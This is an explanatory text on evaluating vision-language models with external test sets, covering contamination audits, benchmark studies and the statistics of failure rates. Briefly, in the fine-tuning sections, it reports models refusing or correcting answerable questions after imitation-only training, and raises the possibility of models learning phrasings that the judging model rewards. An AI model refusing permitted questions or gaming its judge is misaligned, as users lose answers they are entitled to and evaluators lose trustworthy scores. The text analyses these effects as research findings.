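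Requiring both hashes to match reduces false alarms, but it also means that the detector misses a real copy if either hash fails to match. To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues tested the detector on deliberately altered images, using 300 alterations of each kind. It caught all the images that were compressed or shrunk to half size, 97.7% of those brightened by a fifth, and 95.0% of those cropped by 2%. These changes are mild, and the test does not show how often the detector would recognise one panel cut from a six-panel figure, which is a likely form of reuse in scientific papers. Li and colleagues therefore claim only "no confirmed overlap", not that the two sets are free of leaks.

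Their text check has a similar limit, because they did not design it to catch paraphrases. It would flag a question with one word replaced as a near copy 87.8% of the time, but it could easily miss that "How many mugs are on the shelf?" and "Count the cups above the sink" are the same question about the same picture.

The other common method compares embeddings, the vectors a neural network produces for images. It can still match an image after a larger crop or a change of colour, but two pictures may score as highly similar only because their content is similar. CLIP is a risky choice here because the CLIP-blind pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* were visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. An auditor who used CLIP with that threshold would have labelled every pair as copies.

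Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, instead used a network built for copy detection. They checked whether any of the 26.9 million web images used to train their image-text model, CAFT, were also in its six test sets, which contain 25,417 images in total. A similarity threshold of 0.604169, taken from an earlier project, produced 1,195 candidate pairs. Many were only lookalikes, so the pairs still needed manual inspection, which confirmed just 15 test images as copies.

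Woo and colleagues removed the 15 images and their captions and retested three models. The models matched images with long captions, and their score was the percentage of cases in which they ranked the correct match first. Averaged over the affected test sets, no model's score changed by more than 0.02 points, and CAFT's rose slightly. Such small changes are expected when only 0.06% of the test images are copies. However, the audit covered CAFT's training images, and LongCLIP, one of the other two models, started from an existing CLIP model. Removing the images CAFT had seen therefore gives little evidence about what CLIP had seen.

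The list of copies also shows that two test sets, DCI and ShareGPT4V-10k, share a source for at least some of their photographs, although their names and captions differ. Seven of the copies are in DCI and six are in ShareGPT4V-10k, and the file names of all 13 begin with "sa_", the naming style of the images that Meta released with its Segment Anything model.

A third audit found much more overlap in MMAU, a benchmark of questions about audio clips. Some of the clips come from AudioSet, a collection that many developers use for training. In *EvA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a 1,000-question subset of MMAU with 79,555 AudioSet clips they had used to train their model, EvA. They listened to pairs at different levels of similarity and found no consistent duplication below a cosine similarity of 0.80. They therefore removed the 149 items at or above that threshold and called the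 remaining set MMAU-Clean.

The 149 removed items include some clips that merely sound alike, because Xie and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low enough to catch most real copies. On two other benchmarks, MMAR and MMSU, they listened to the highly similar pairs and found no shared recordings, so they kept all the items, including good ones that the threshold alone would have removed.

All seven models tested scored lower on MMAU-Clean than on the original 1,000 questions. On questions about what can be heard in a clip, the drop ranged from 0.75 points for EvA to 3.73 for Step-Audio-2-mini. These drops look small because most questions were kept. The published percentages imply that Step-Audio-2-mini answered about 90% of the removed questions of this kind correctly, against 67% of those that remained. It may have trained on the same clips, or the removed questions may have been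 easier, perhaps because their clips contained clearer sounds.

EvA offers a partial check, because Xie and colleagues know that it trained on the AudioSet clips. It beat Kimi-Audio, the model they built it on, by about 10 points on the removed questions and 11 points on the rest. If training on the clips had helped EvA much, its lead would probably have been larger on the removed questions. But there were only 51 removed questions, and Kimi-Audio may have trained on the same clips.

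These three audits used different detectors, so their thresholds are not interchangeable. A cosine similarity of 0.80 between two sound embeddings has no fixed relation to 0.60 between two image embeddings, so the kitchen researcher would have to look at pairs from her own material to find a sensible cut-off. She should also check the photographs above the cut-off before deleting them. Those most similar to COCO's will often be ordinary kitchens, and removing them all may leave her with mostly unusual ones.

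### Training data that nobody outside can inspect

All three audits compared a benchmark with training data that the auditors had access to. This comparison is impossible for many VLMs because their developers do not release the training data. Lin and colleagues surveyed 93 models with at least some published components. For several families, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, they could not determine whether the training data included COCO.

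An auditor cannot search for copies without the training data, and questioning the model is a poor substitute. If a VLM recites an obscure caption word for word, it has probably seen that caption, but a failure to recite it proves little, since a model can learn from a photograph without being able to repeat anything about it. Even a published list of web images may not be enough, because pictures disappear and a later auditor may be unable to download everything that an earlier model learned from. If the auditor does have all the images, the detector can still miss altered copies.

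If photographs were already online when a model was being trained, nobody outside the developer can certify that the model did not learn from them. New photographs come closest to a guarantee. If a researcher photographs her own kitchen after a developer has released a model's weights for download, that version cannot have trained on her pictures. If she can reach the model only through the developer's servers, she has to trust what the developer says about when training ended. In either case, the model may still have trained on thousands of photographs of very similar objects.

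In *OODBench*, Lin and colleagues look for objects that are visible in a photograph but that a model's training is unlikely to have linked to it, such as something small in the background that no caption mentions. The photograph itself does not have to be new. They use CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each labelled object matches its image, and flag the pair if the score is very low or if some other object scores higher. The hard group contains pairs flagged using both models' scores. They then ask a VLM whether the object is present.

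They tested this idea on 50 models that disclose their training data and did use COCO. They applied the same selection to COCO's training photographs, and then searched each model's captions, dialogues and other training text for any mention of the flagged object in connection with that photograph. For a model *m*, the overlap rate is

*r*ₘ = *H*ₘ / |*C*|,

where |*C*| is the number of flagged pairs and *H*ₘ is the number that the training text mentions. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for this rate was no more than 5% for 49 of the 50 models, and no more than 2% for 27 of them. From the 49, Lin and colleagues infer that at least 89% of comparable open models would also have little overlap.

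This is good evidence that the training text rarely names the flagged objects, but it doesn't show that the photographs are unfamiliar, because the models in this check had trained on those same photographs. The 89% is also less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the models as 50 separate observations when many are versions of each other, including seven sizes of InternVL2.5. Of the ten VLMs that Lin and colleagues then tested with *OODBench*, only InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 belong to families selected for this audit.

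For closed models, Lin and colleagues rely on accuracy. GPT-4o scored 92.0% on ordinary pairs and 65.1% on the hard group, and Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. Because these drops are similar in size to those of open models, they argue that the hard pairs lie outside the closed models' training distribution too. The inference is weak, since a model could do badly on a half-hidden spoon because it is hard to see, however often similar spoons appeared in its training data. Lin and colleagues also drew the ordinary pairs at random from those they had not flagged, without matching them to the hard pairs, so the ordinary pairs probably contain larger and clearer objects. A fall in accuracy shows that the hard group is difficult, but a researcher who also takes it as proof that the group was new to the model cannot then use newness to explain the fall.

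The data-curation company DatologyAI uses a different standard in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026), which tests whether better selection of training data improves a VLM's results on 20 public benchmarks. The team calls a benchmark "out-of-distribution" if they did not use it to guide their choices about the data, whatever its subject or source. Nine of the 20 benchmarks met this definition. The team also removed training examples that overlapped with any of the 20.

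This kind of separation is practical because a team can know its own decisions even when it knows nothing about a model's earlier training. The average score rose 15.4 points, from 55.1% to 70.5%, on the 11 benchmarks that had guided the team, and 7.2 points, from 52.2% to 59.4%, on the other nine. The difference between these gains does not measure the effect of the team's decisions, because the two groups contain different tasks. Four of the 11 benchmarks test whether a model can locate objects in an image. Without those four, the average gain on the rest of the 11 was only 4.8 points, less than on the other nine.

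A benchmark that did not guide the choices can still share an image source with one that did. RefCOCO, one of the 11 benchmarks that guided the choices, uses COCO images, and so does part of CVBench-2D, one of the nine that did not. To rule out the peculiarities of COCO images as an explanation, a team would also need to check where each benchmark's images came from.

For the kitchen researcher, decisions are the easiest level to control and the easiest to spoil by accident. Suppose she tries her prompt on the new photographs, notices that the VLM answers "several" instead of giving a number, and rewrites the prompt. Even if the change is sensible, she has used the external set to shape the test. She can avoid this by setting aside a few of the new photographs for such trials, leaving them out of the results, and finalising the prompt and scoring rule before she runs the model on the rest.

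## Three external sets and what they found

The kitchen researcher can now build her external set. The order of the steps matters because any choice she makes after seeing the model's answers may be unconsciously biased towards the result she expects.

1. She writes down her rule for overlapping objects and her prediction that the VLM will miscount them more often than objects that stand apart.
2. She lists sources that could supply kitchen photographs and rules out those that lead back to COCO, such as GQA and LVIS. A collection of holiday-cottage advertisements stays in, and so do pictures she takes herself.
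3. She searches the remaining photographs for copies of COCO images, inspects the likely matches by eye, and sets a few photographs aside for trying out prompts.
4. She goes through the rest in random order and keeps those that fit the rule. For each one, she finds a matched control in which the mugs are also about the same size. The question has the same wording in both cases, and the model plays no part in the choice.
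5. Two people count the objects in every photograph, controls included, without seeing the model's answers. She drops the items on which they cannot agree and reports how many there were. If she rechecked only the items that the model got wrong, her corrections could raise its score but never lower it.
6. She fixes the prompt, the scoring rule, the main comparison, and the result that would count against her prediction. She also decides how to treat answers that her scoring program cannot read. In one test by Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, accuracy was 80.0% when they left such answers out and 76.7% when they counted them as wrong.
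7. She runs the models on the original benchmark and the external set with the same settings, and reports every result.

Three studies from 2026 followed parts of this procedure. Each left something out that limits what its external results can show.

### Ambiguous questions, from COCO to GQA

If a photograph shows several cars, the question "What color is the car?" has no single right answer. Dai and colleagues tested whether VLMs respond accordingly. They used COCO to build 457 ambiguous items like this one and 330 controls in which only one object fits the description, all selected by content. On an ambiguous item, the model should list the candidates or ask which one the user means. On a control, it should commit to an answer, which is not scored for correctness.

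When asked plainly, the five VLMs gave a single answer for 95.8% to 100% of the ambiguous COCO items. They also did so for 96.3% of the controls, where it was the correct behaviour. A model that always gave a single answer, regardless of the image, would score almost the same.

The external set has 100 ambiguous items and 96 controls from GQA. The models failed in the same way on this set, committing to one answer on 78% to 100% of the ambiguous items.

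Dai and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to see the other cars or saw them and ignored them. In one condition, they marked the relevant objects in the image but gave no further guidance. In another, they added a structured prompt telling the model to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, then decide whether to answer, list them or ask. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous items that each model handled correctly.

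| Model | Plain question, COCO | Plain question, GQA | Marks only, COCO | Marks only, GQA | Structured prompt, COCO | Structured prompt, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 88.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 31.0 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 48.0 | 89.0 | 61.0 |

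Marking the objects made little difference to GPT, Qwen and Mistral on either source, whereas the structured prompt worked well on both. When a further condition required the models to list the candidates before answering, all except Gemini still often chose just one, in 49% to 85% of cases on COCO and 47% to 69% on GQA. This supports the claim that these models detect the alternatives but don't take them into account. The evidence is weaker for GLM, since marks alone raised its score from 0% to 31% on GQA.

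Gemini did better on GQA than on COCO when asked plainly, but the marks and the structured prompt helped it less on GQA. The five-model average hides this difference, because with the structured prompt it fell only from 89.4% to 84.0%. The Gemini comparison uses just 100 items from each source, since Dai and colleagues capped the COCO runs of Gemini, GLM and Mistral at that number, but a fall of 28 points is large for samples of this size.

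The paper gives no scores for the GQA controls. Without them, we can't tell whether Gemini scored 20% on plain questions because it noticed more of the ambiguities or because it asked for clarification more often on any question, ambiguous or not.

Some of the apparent failures on GQA may also be reasonable answers scored as errors. GQA's photographs share origins with COCO's and also tend to be cluttered, so many of the "ambiguous" ones may show one car in the foreground and others far behind it. Someone asked about "the car" in such a picture might reasonably describe the nearest one. This answer would count as an error under the scoring rule used for both sets, so the GQA result cannot show whether the rule is too strict. The structured prompt may also have helped partly by telling the models that listing or asking was allowed.

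A prompt that fixes a failure on two sources may not help with another task. Dai and colleagues tried a related prompt on VSR, a benchmark of statements about the relative positions of objects. On 100 items, Gemini's accuracy rose from 44% to 87%, while Mistral's fell from 73% to 70%. On 400 items, Qwen's fell from 78.5% to 77.5%.

### When training removes the failure

In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) trained models to avoid the failure they had found. They therefore had to check both whether models without this training also failed on the external set and whether the trained models still did better there.

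A failure recurring on an external set is a different finding from a fine-tuning gain carrying over to it. Suppose the kitchen researcher fine-tunes her VLM (trains it further) on COCO photographs of overlapping mugs. Let *A*₀ be the original model's accuracy on the external set and *A*₁ the fine-tuned model's. She can check whether the failure recurred by comparing *A*₀ with the original model's accuracy on matched controls, and whether the gain carried over by calculating *A*₁ − *A*₀.

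Whether the failure recurs on new photographs and whether fine-tuning raises the score there are separate questions. The original model might miscount on the new photographs, and the fine-tuned model might do no better because it has only learned which counts are common in COCO kitchens. Or the original model might handle overlapping objects well but sometimes answer "several", which scores zero. If fine-tuning taught it always to give a number, its score would rise even though the original failure had not recurred.

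### New images, same question writers

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, KoNA, covers five kinds of question that a model should not simply answer. The question may contain a false premise, ask for a detail that is hidden or blurred, or ask about something no photograph could establish, such as a stranger's intentions. It may also ask the model to perform a physical task or help with something harmful.

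Each image comes with three questions. For example, one photograph shows a sign with a large cat followed by two small ones. The single question is whether there are three small cats. The compound question is whether "the three small cats" are wearing collars, so the model has to correct the number and answer the part about collars. The third question, about the two small cats' collars, contains no mistake. It is a good matched control because it uses the same photograph and nearly the same words.

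GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions for images from COCO and Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs. An automatic filter removed faulty questions, and paid workers then checked the test items by copying out the part of each question that called for a correction or refusal. About a tenth of the questions were decoys with no such part, and Kim and colleagues rejected the work of anyone who flagged them. The filtering and checks left 1,500 test images.

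The external set contains 750 images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, excluding any that overlap with COCO or Open Images. The question generation and automatic filter were the same as before, so the main change is the image source. The paper describes no human check of these items, so the CC3M labels may be less reliable. The models' original training data may also have included CC3M images, although the fine-tuning did not use them.

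On compound questions, the untrained models did about as poorly on CC3M as on the original test set. GPT-5 scored 42% on the original set and 39% on CC3M, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39% and 40%, and none of the six untrained models' scores changed by more than four points. Some category scores changed more than these averages. On single questions, GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 87% for false premises and fell from 58% to 45% for hidden details.

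This is good evidence that the failure does not depend on pictures from COCO or Open Images. However, GPT-5 and Gemini wrote the questions in both sets, so we cannot tell from these results whether the failure would persist if someone else wrote them.

Some of the failures also seem to occur because models aren't told which response the benchmark expects. A model asked to prepare a pizza passes only if it responds that it cannot. Gemini passed 12% of single questions about physical tasks at first, and 98% after a prompt explained when to correct, express doubt or refuse. Kim and colleagues do not report results with this prompt on CC3M. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

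### How far the fine-tuning gain carried

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two small VLMs, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,300 examples. They first trained the models to imitate 1,200 reference answers, most of them to compound questions. They then used the other 100 examples for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer scored 1 if it handled the faulty part of the question correctly and got the rest right, 0.7 if it handled the faulty part correctly but made a factual error elsewhere, and 0 if it mishandled the faulty part.

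The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly before and after fine-tuning. The first six rows are for compound questions. To make the questions based on HaloQuest, MM-SafetyBench, R-Bench and UPD, four existing benchmarks of related failures, Kim and colleagues added an answerable part to each original question. The last row is for 250 questions from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked aloud about photographs. These keep their original wording, but GPT-5-mini helped select them for having both an answerable and an unanswerable part.

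| Test questions | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| KoNA, COCO and Open Images | 10 → 90 | 11 → 87 |
| KoNA, CC3M | 11 → 88 | 7 → 86 |
| HaloQuest, extended | 25 → 62 | 18 → 62 |
| MM-SafetyBench, extended | 17 → 60 | 6 → 62 |
| R-Bench, extended | 24 → 56 | 28 → 53 |
| UPD, extended | 16 → 60 | 16 → 56 |
| VizWiz | 32 → 72 | 39 → 73 |

The gain carried over to CC3M almost in full. It was 76 to 80 points on KoNA's questions, whichever images they used, but 25 to 56 points on the other benchmarks. Those benchmarks also test different things, so the comparison is not exact, but the smaller gains suggest that what the models learned is partly tied to how KoNA's questions are written. The CC3M set could not reveal this because it uses the KoNA questions.

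The original single questions from the four benchmarks give a further indication, because KoNA's generators were not used to write them. InternVL3-2B improved by 8 to 31 points on all four. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on two, stayed at 57% on R-Bench, and fell from 75% to 65% on MM-SafetyBench.

GPT-5-mini both awarded the rewards during training and judged the final answers, so the models may have learned phrasings that it scores more highly. Human judges agreed with it on 94.8% of decisions in a sample of 640 outputs. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 80 points, provided the sample included enough answers from the fine-tuned models.

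Fine-tuning also slightly lowered scores on fully answerable questions, from 77% to 70% for InternVL3-2B and from 73% to 71% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When Kim and colleagues left such questions out of an imitation-only version of the training, the scores dropped to 38% and 53%, because the models refused or corrected questions that were fine. They give no scores for fully answerable questions on CC3M, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models refused needlessly more often on the new images.

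### Questions written to need the image

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, start from the claim that VLMs often answer from a question's wording and memorised knowledge instead of looking at the image. They collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks, covering charts, documents, everyday scenes, puzzles and mathematics. Each image kept its original question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions with reference answers. It wrote three of these with help from the original question or from simpler questions about the image, and the fourth, called "Vision-Grounded", from the image alone.

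The table gives accuracy for two of the eleven models tested, and the share of Gemini's reference answers that human reviewers changed.

| Question | Basis for the question, besides the image | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-4 Multimodal | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 69.3% | 49.8% | n/a |
| Question-Guided | Original question | 45.7% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Subquestion-Guided | Simpler questions, written together | 56.8% | 22.6% | 11.7% |
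| Multi-Signal | Original question and simpler ones, written in turn | 58.7% | 29.1% | 11.9% |
| Vision-Grounded | Nothing | 42.0% | 10.0% | 42.8% |

In the main results, every model does worst on the Vision-Grounded questions. The size of the drop is uncertain for the stronger models because the published figures conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 31.6% in the main results, but its scores for the six subject categories, weighted by size, average about 48%. For GPT-5 mini, the figures are 33.3% and 49%, and the higher figure would exceed its score on Question-Guided items. With either figure, both models do worse than on the original questions. For the five weakest models, the two sets of figures agree.

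Singla and colleagues also ran six of the models without the images, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, which shows that the questions need the image. But a model that answers wrongly when given the image may still have used it. It may have misread a chart, or read it correctly and made an arithmetic mistake. Low scores on these questions are therefore only indirect evidence of guessing.

### What the corrected answers mean

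Reviewers changed 231 of the 540 reference answers to Vision-Grounded questions, or 42.8%. Singla and colleagues think this suggests that the questions are hard. It also suggests that Gemini often could not answer its own questions correctly, so a benchmark that kept its answers would have marked many correct responses as wrong. The scores use the reviewers' answers, which removes much of this label noise (wrong or ambiguous reference answers). Some probably remains, since questions that Gemini got wrong may also be hard for reviewers.

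The agreement figures make the 42.8% harder to interpret. Two or three reviewers judged whether each of Gemini's answers was correct. For Vision-Grounded questions, they agreed 98.3% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. Alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Here *D*ₒ is 0.017, so *D*ₑ must be about 0.12. If reviewers mark a share *p* of the answers wrong, *D*ₑ is roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 6.5%. If they had marked 42.8% wrong with the same level of agreement, alpha would have been about 0.97.

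So either the reported figures contain an error or reviewers changed many answers they did not consider wrong, perhaps to make them clearer. If they mostly reworded answers, fewer than 42.8% of the original labels were wrong. If they replaced two in five answers with different ones, remaining label noise could explain part of the gap between Vision-Grounded and the other questions.

Singla and colleagues gave the models worked examples based on the questions that Gemini had used as a starting point. The most suitable kind of example raised average accuracy by 8 to 18.5 points, which suggests that many of these questions are answerable. The researchers could not run this check on the Vision-Grounded variant, whose answers were most in doubt, because its questions have no such starting point.

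### Did guessing return on the external set?

Of the 200 questions in the external set, 160 come from six benchmarks outside the original 21. The other 40 come from ViLP, a test designed to detect when a model relies on textual priors, meaning a question's wording and remembered facts.

Singla and colleagues call the six sources "provenance-clean" and used a perceptual hash to remove near copies. MathVerse, one of the six, and MathVista, one of the 21, could still share an origin, since both contain maths problems with figures. A careful audit would trace the geometry problems in each to their original source. Any geometry problems shared by the two full benchmarks would be irrelevant if all the MathVista images came from the three subsets named in the appendix, IQTest, PaperQA and FunctionQA. In any case, MathVerse supplies only 26 of the 200 questions.

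The untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 40.9% on the external set. This score does not show a return to guessing, because a model can get difficult chart and puzzle questions wrong for many reasons, and Singla and colleagues did not run the model on the questions without the images. The ViLP items are the most relevant to guessing, but the paper gives no separate score for them.

The gain from fine-tuning carried over to the external set. Singla and colleagues trained four adapters (small sets of extra weights added to the model), one for each type of new question. They used 440 of the images for training and kept 100 for testing. The adapters improved accuracy on the test images by 17.1 to 26.7 points. On the external set, the Question-Guided adapter scored 58.4%, a gain of 17.5 points, and the other three scored between 48.6% and 52.6%.

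What the adapters learned is less clear. The Question-Guided gain is about 35 extra correct answers out of 200. These could include most of the 40 ViLP items, which would suggest that the model now relies less on textual priors. But they could also all come from the other 160 questions, and the model may just have improved at charts and puzzles.

Better-formatted answers may also explain part of the gain. Training gave a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for proper format, which required the model to end its reasoning with a particular marker and then give an answer. Singla and colleagues accept that the format reward may have inflated the gains on the 100 test images, but they think the external gain is unaffected because the reward did not target those questions. That does not follow, since a model that has learned to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly will do so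 on other questions too. They could estimate this effect by training another adapter with the format reward alone and testing it on the same 200 questions.

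## Measuring whether the failure returns

Suppose the VLM miscounts the overlapping objects in 35% of the kitchen researcher's external photographs. She cannot tell from this figure whether overlap caused the errors, because the photographs may be difficult for other reasons, such as dim light or an odd camera angle, and the new questions may add difficulty too. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) measures how far the images and questions in several test sets lie from a model's fine-tuning data. Performance fell as the distance grew, with a correlation of -0.63 for questions, -0.74 for images and -0.78 for the two together. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports the same trend for blurred or frosted images and for text with typing errors.

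A new source can therefore lower a score in several ways at once. But dim light also makes it harder to count mugs that stand apart, so the researcher can use her matched controls to estimate how hard the new photographs are in general.

### The excess failure rate

Let E(P, *s*) be the error rate on items with the failure property from source *s*, as before, and let E(C, *s*) be the error rate on matched controls from the same source. The excess failure rate is

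X(*s*) = E(P, *s*) − E(C, *s*).

Any difficulty that adds the same number of errors to both groups cancels out. The researcher calculates the excess for each source and compares the two.

Suppose 100 of her 200 COCO photographs show overlapping objects and the other 100 are suitable controls. The VLM miscounts in 60 of the overlap photographs and 20 of the controls, which accounts for her original 80 errors. Her external set also has 100 photographs in each group.

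| Source | Errors with overlap | Errors on controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| External set | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

The VLM still miscounts more often when objects overlap, but the excess is half what it was in COCO. If it had also miscounted in 35% of the external controls, the excess would have been zero, and the 35% error rate for overlapping objects would not have been evidence that overlap makes counting harder. The COCO excess may be too high because of selection bias, since she noticed the overlap while looking at the errors it was calculated from.

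### How precise the estimates are

Another 100 kitchen photographs would give slightly different error rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger supply. For an error rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. For the difference between two independent groups, the squared standard errors add up. The interval on the external excess therefore extends

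1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.12

in each direction, so the excess is 20 points, plus or minus 12. Zero lies outside this range, which is fairly good evidence that overlapping objects are harder for the VLM in the new source too. The size of the effect is much less certain, since anything from 8 to 32 points fits the data. The fall from 40 to 20 points is less certain still, because it depends on four error rates. Its interval is plus or minus 17 points, so the true fall could be as small as 3 points or as large as 37.

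Matching can narrow these intervals. If a photograph of overlapping mugs and its control come from the same dim kitchen, the VLM may well fail on both, and she can analyse the difference within each pair. Miller recommends this analysis for two models answering the same questions, and the same formula works for matched photographs. If the errors in each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the interval on the external excess would shrink from 12 points to about 10.

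Small categories give very imprecise results. If 27 of the external photographs show cutlery in jars and the VLM errs on about half, the interval is plus or minus 19 points, or 31% to 69%. An error rate of 40% on mugs falls inside that range, so she should not conclude from it that cutlery is harder. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no errors in 27 photographs, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit of about 13%.

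She can do this calculation before collecting anything. With error rates like those above and 100 photographs per group, she would have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of about 17 points, but would often miss a smaller one. Miller calls this threshold the minimum detectable effect and suggests calculating it to decide whether a test is worth running.

### Chance levels and score limits

The answer format can change the excess even if the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *m* options on the rest. Its error rate is

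(1 − *k*)(1 − 1/*m*).

When the VLM has to supply a number, a guess is rarely right. If it can count correctly in 40% of the photographs with overlap and 80% of the controls, its error rates will be close to the 60% and 20% in the COCO example. With yes/no questions, half of its guesses would be right, so the same counting ability would give error rates of 30% and 10%. The excess would fall from 40 points to 20 only because the question format changed. Dividing each excess by 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of answer options, corrects for this only roughly, because models seldom guess evenly among the options.

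A score at chance level gives little information about why a model failed. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested 12 models that take video as input. When asked to choose the camera's movement from six options, half the models scored at or below the chance rate of about 17%. These models could hardly do worse, so adding fog to the videos would produce little or no increase in errors, even if fog made the task much harder. In another task, a self-described expert made a false claim about the video and asked whether it was true. All but one model scored below the chance rate of 50%. A score well below chance is more informative because it means the model systematically prefers the wrong answer, in this case by agreeing with the false claim.

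The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. If the VLM counts perfectly in both groups, the excess is zero, but harder photographs might still reveal an effect of overlap. Human scores help show how much room a model has to improve. People scored between 78% and 100% on the two-way and six-way tasks that Sethuraman and colleagues used. Where people reach only 78%, some of a model's errors may come from unclear items.

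### Repeated answers and shared photographs

Many VLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give "five" on one run and "six" on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. The researcher can reduce this noise by asking each question *K* times and averaging the answers. If Var(*x*) is how much the true difficulty varies between questions and σ² is the average randomness of a single answer, the variance of the final score is

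(Var(*x*) + σ²/*K*)/*n*.

Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent results, so an evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error.

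Miller advises against making the model always give its most likely answer, because this changes the behaviour under test and can turn randomness in the answers into larger differences between questions. In one of his examples, the variance between questions, Var(*x*), rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

Asking several questions about one photograph causes a similar problem, because a single flaw in the picture can make the VLM fail on all of them. With *m* questions per photograph and a correlation of *r* between their scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Suppose each group of 100 external items came from 25 photographs, with four questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 2.5 times as large, and the interval on the 20-point excess would widen from 12 points to about 18.

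The effect can be larger in practice. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose by only 10%, so the researcher has to calculate the correction from her own data.

### Making many comparisons

If she tests five VLMs on mugs, spoons, plates and glasses, she makes 20 comparisons. If overlap has no effect in any of them, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the usual threshold. If the comparisons are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only one "significant" result, say spoons in one model, would be misleading.

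Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive across 20 comparisons to 5%. The researcher orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest, where a *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. The researcher then compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The correction makes real effects harder to detect, but choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this loss.

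The number of comparisons also affects how many controls a study needs. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) used 12 methods to pick out sets of attention heads in a VLM. Attention heads are the components that determine which parts of the input a model draws on. The study then tested whether blocking each set's access to the image did more damage than blocking random heads from the same layers. Seven of the sets beat every one of their random controls, but five of these had only 20 controls each. With 20 controls, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is far too large for the first step of Holm's correction with 12 comparisons (0.05/12, or about 0.0042). The other two sets had 250 controls each, and beating all 250 gives a *p*-value of 1/251, or about 0.0040, which only just passes.

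### When there is no significant difference

Suppose the researcher could find only 20 external photographs per group, and the VLM miscounted in 7 of those with overlap and 3 of the controls. The error rates are again 35% and 15%, but the interval on the excess now runs from about −6 to 46 points. That range includes both zero and 40 points, the excess in COCO, so her data are consistent with the failure having vanished or having returned at full strength. She therefore can't conclude from the lack of a significant difference that the failure did not return.

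To show that two rates are practically equal, she needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference she would still regard as unimportant. She might decide that an excess of less than 10 points would not matter. The usual equivalence test then requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −10 and +10. It uses the 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% error rate. She has to choose the margin before she sees the results, because otherwise she could pick one to fit her interval.

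If the true error rate is 15% in both external groups, she needs about 220 photographs in each for an 80% chance of showing that the excess is within 10 points of zero. Showing that the excess is the same in two sources, to within 10 points, takes more. If it is 40 points in both, with error rates of 60% and 20%, she needs nearly 700 photographs in each of the four groups. So 100 items per group are far too few to support a claim that a failure is "equally strong" on a new source.

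### Accuracy on the line

Testing more models does not necessarily solve the problem, because their scores often fall together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller (a different Miller), Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on test data from the same source as their training data with their accuracy on other data. They plotted each model as a point on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%. In many of the comparisons, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

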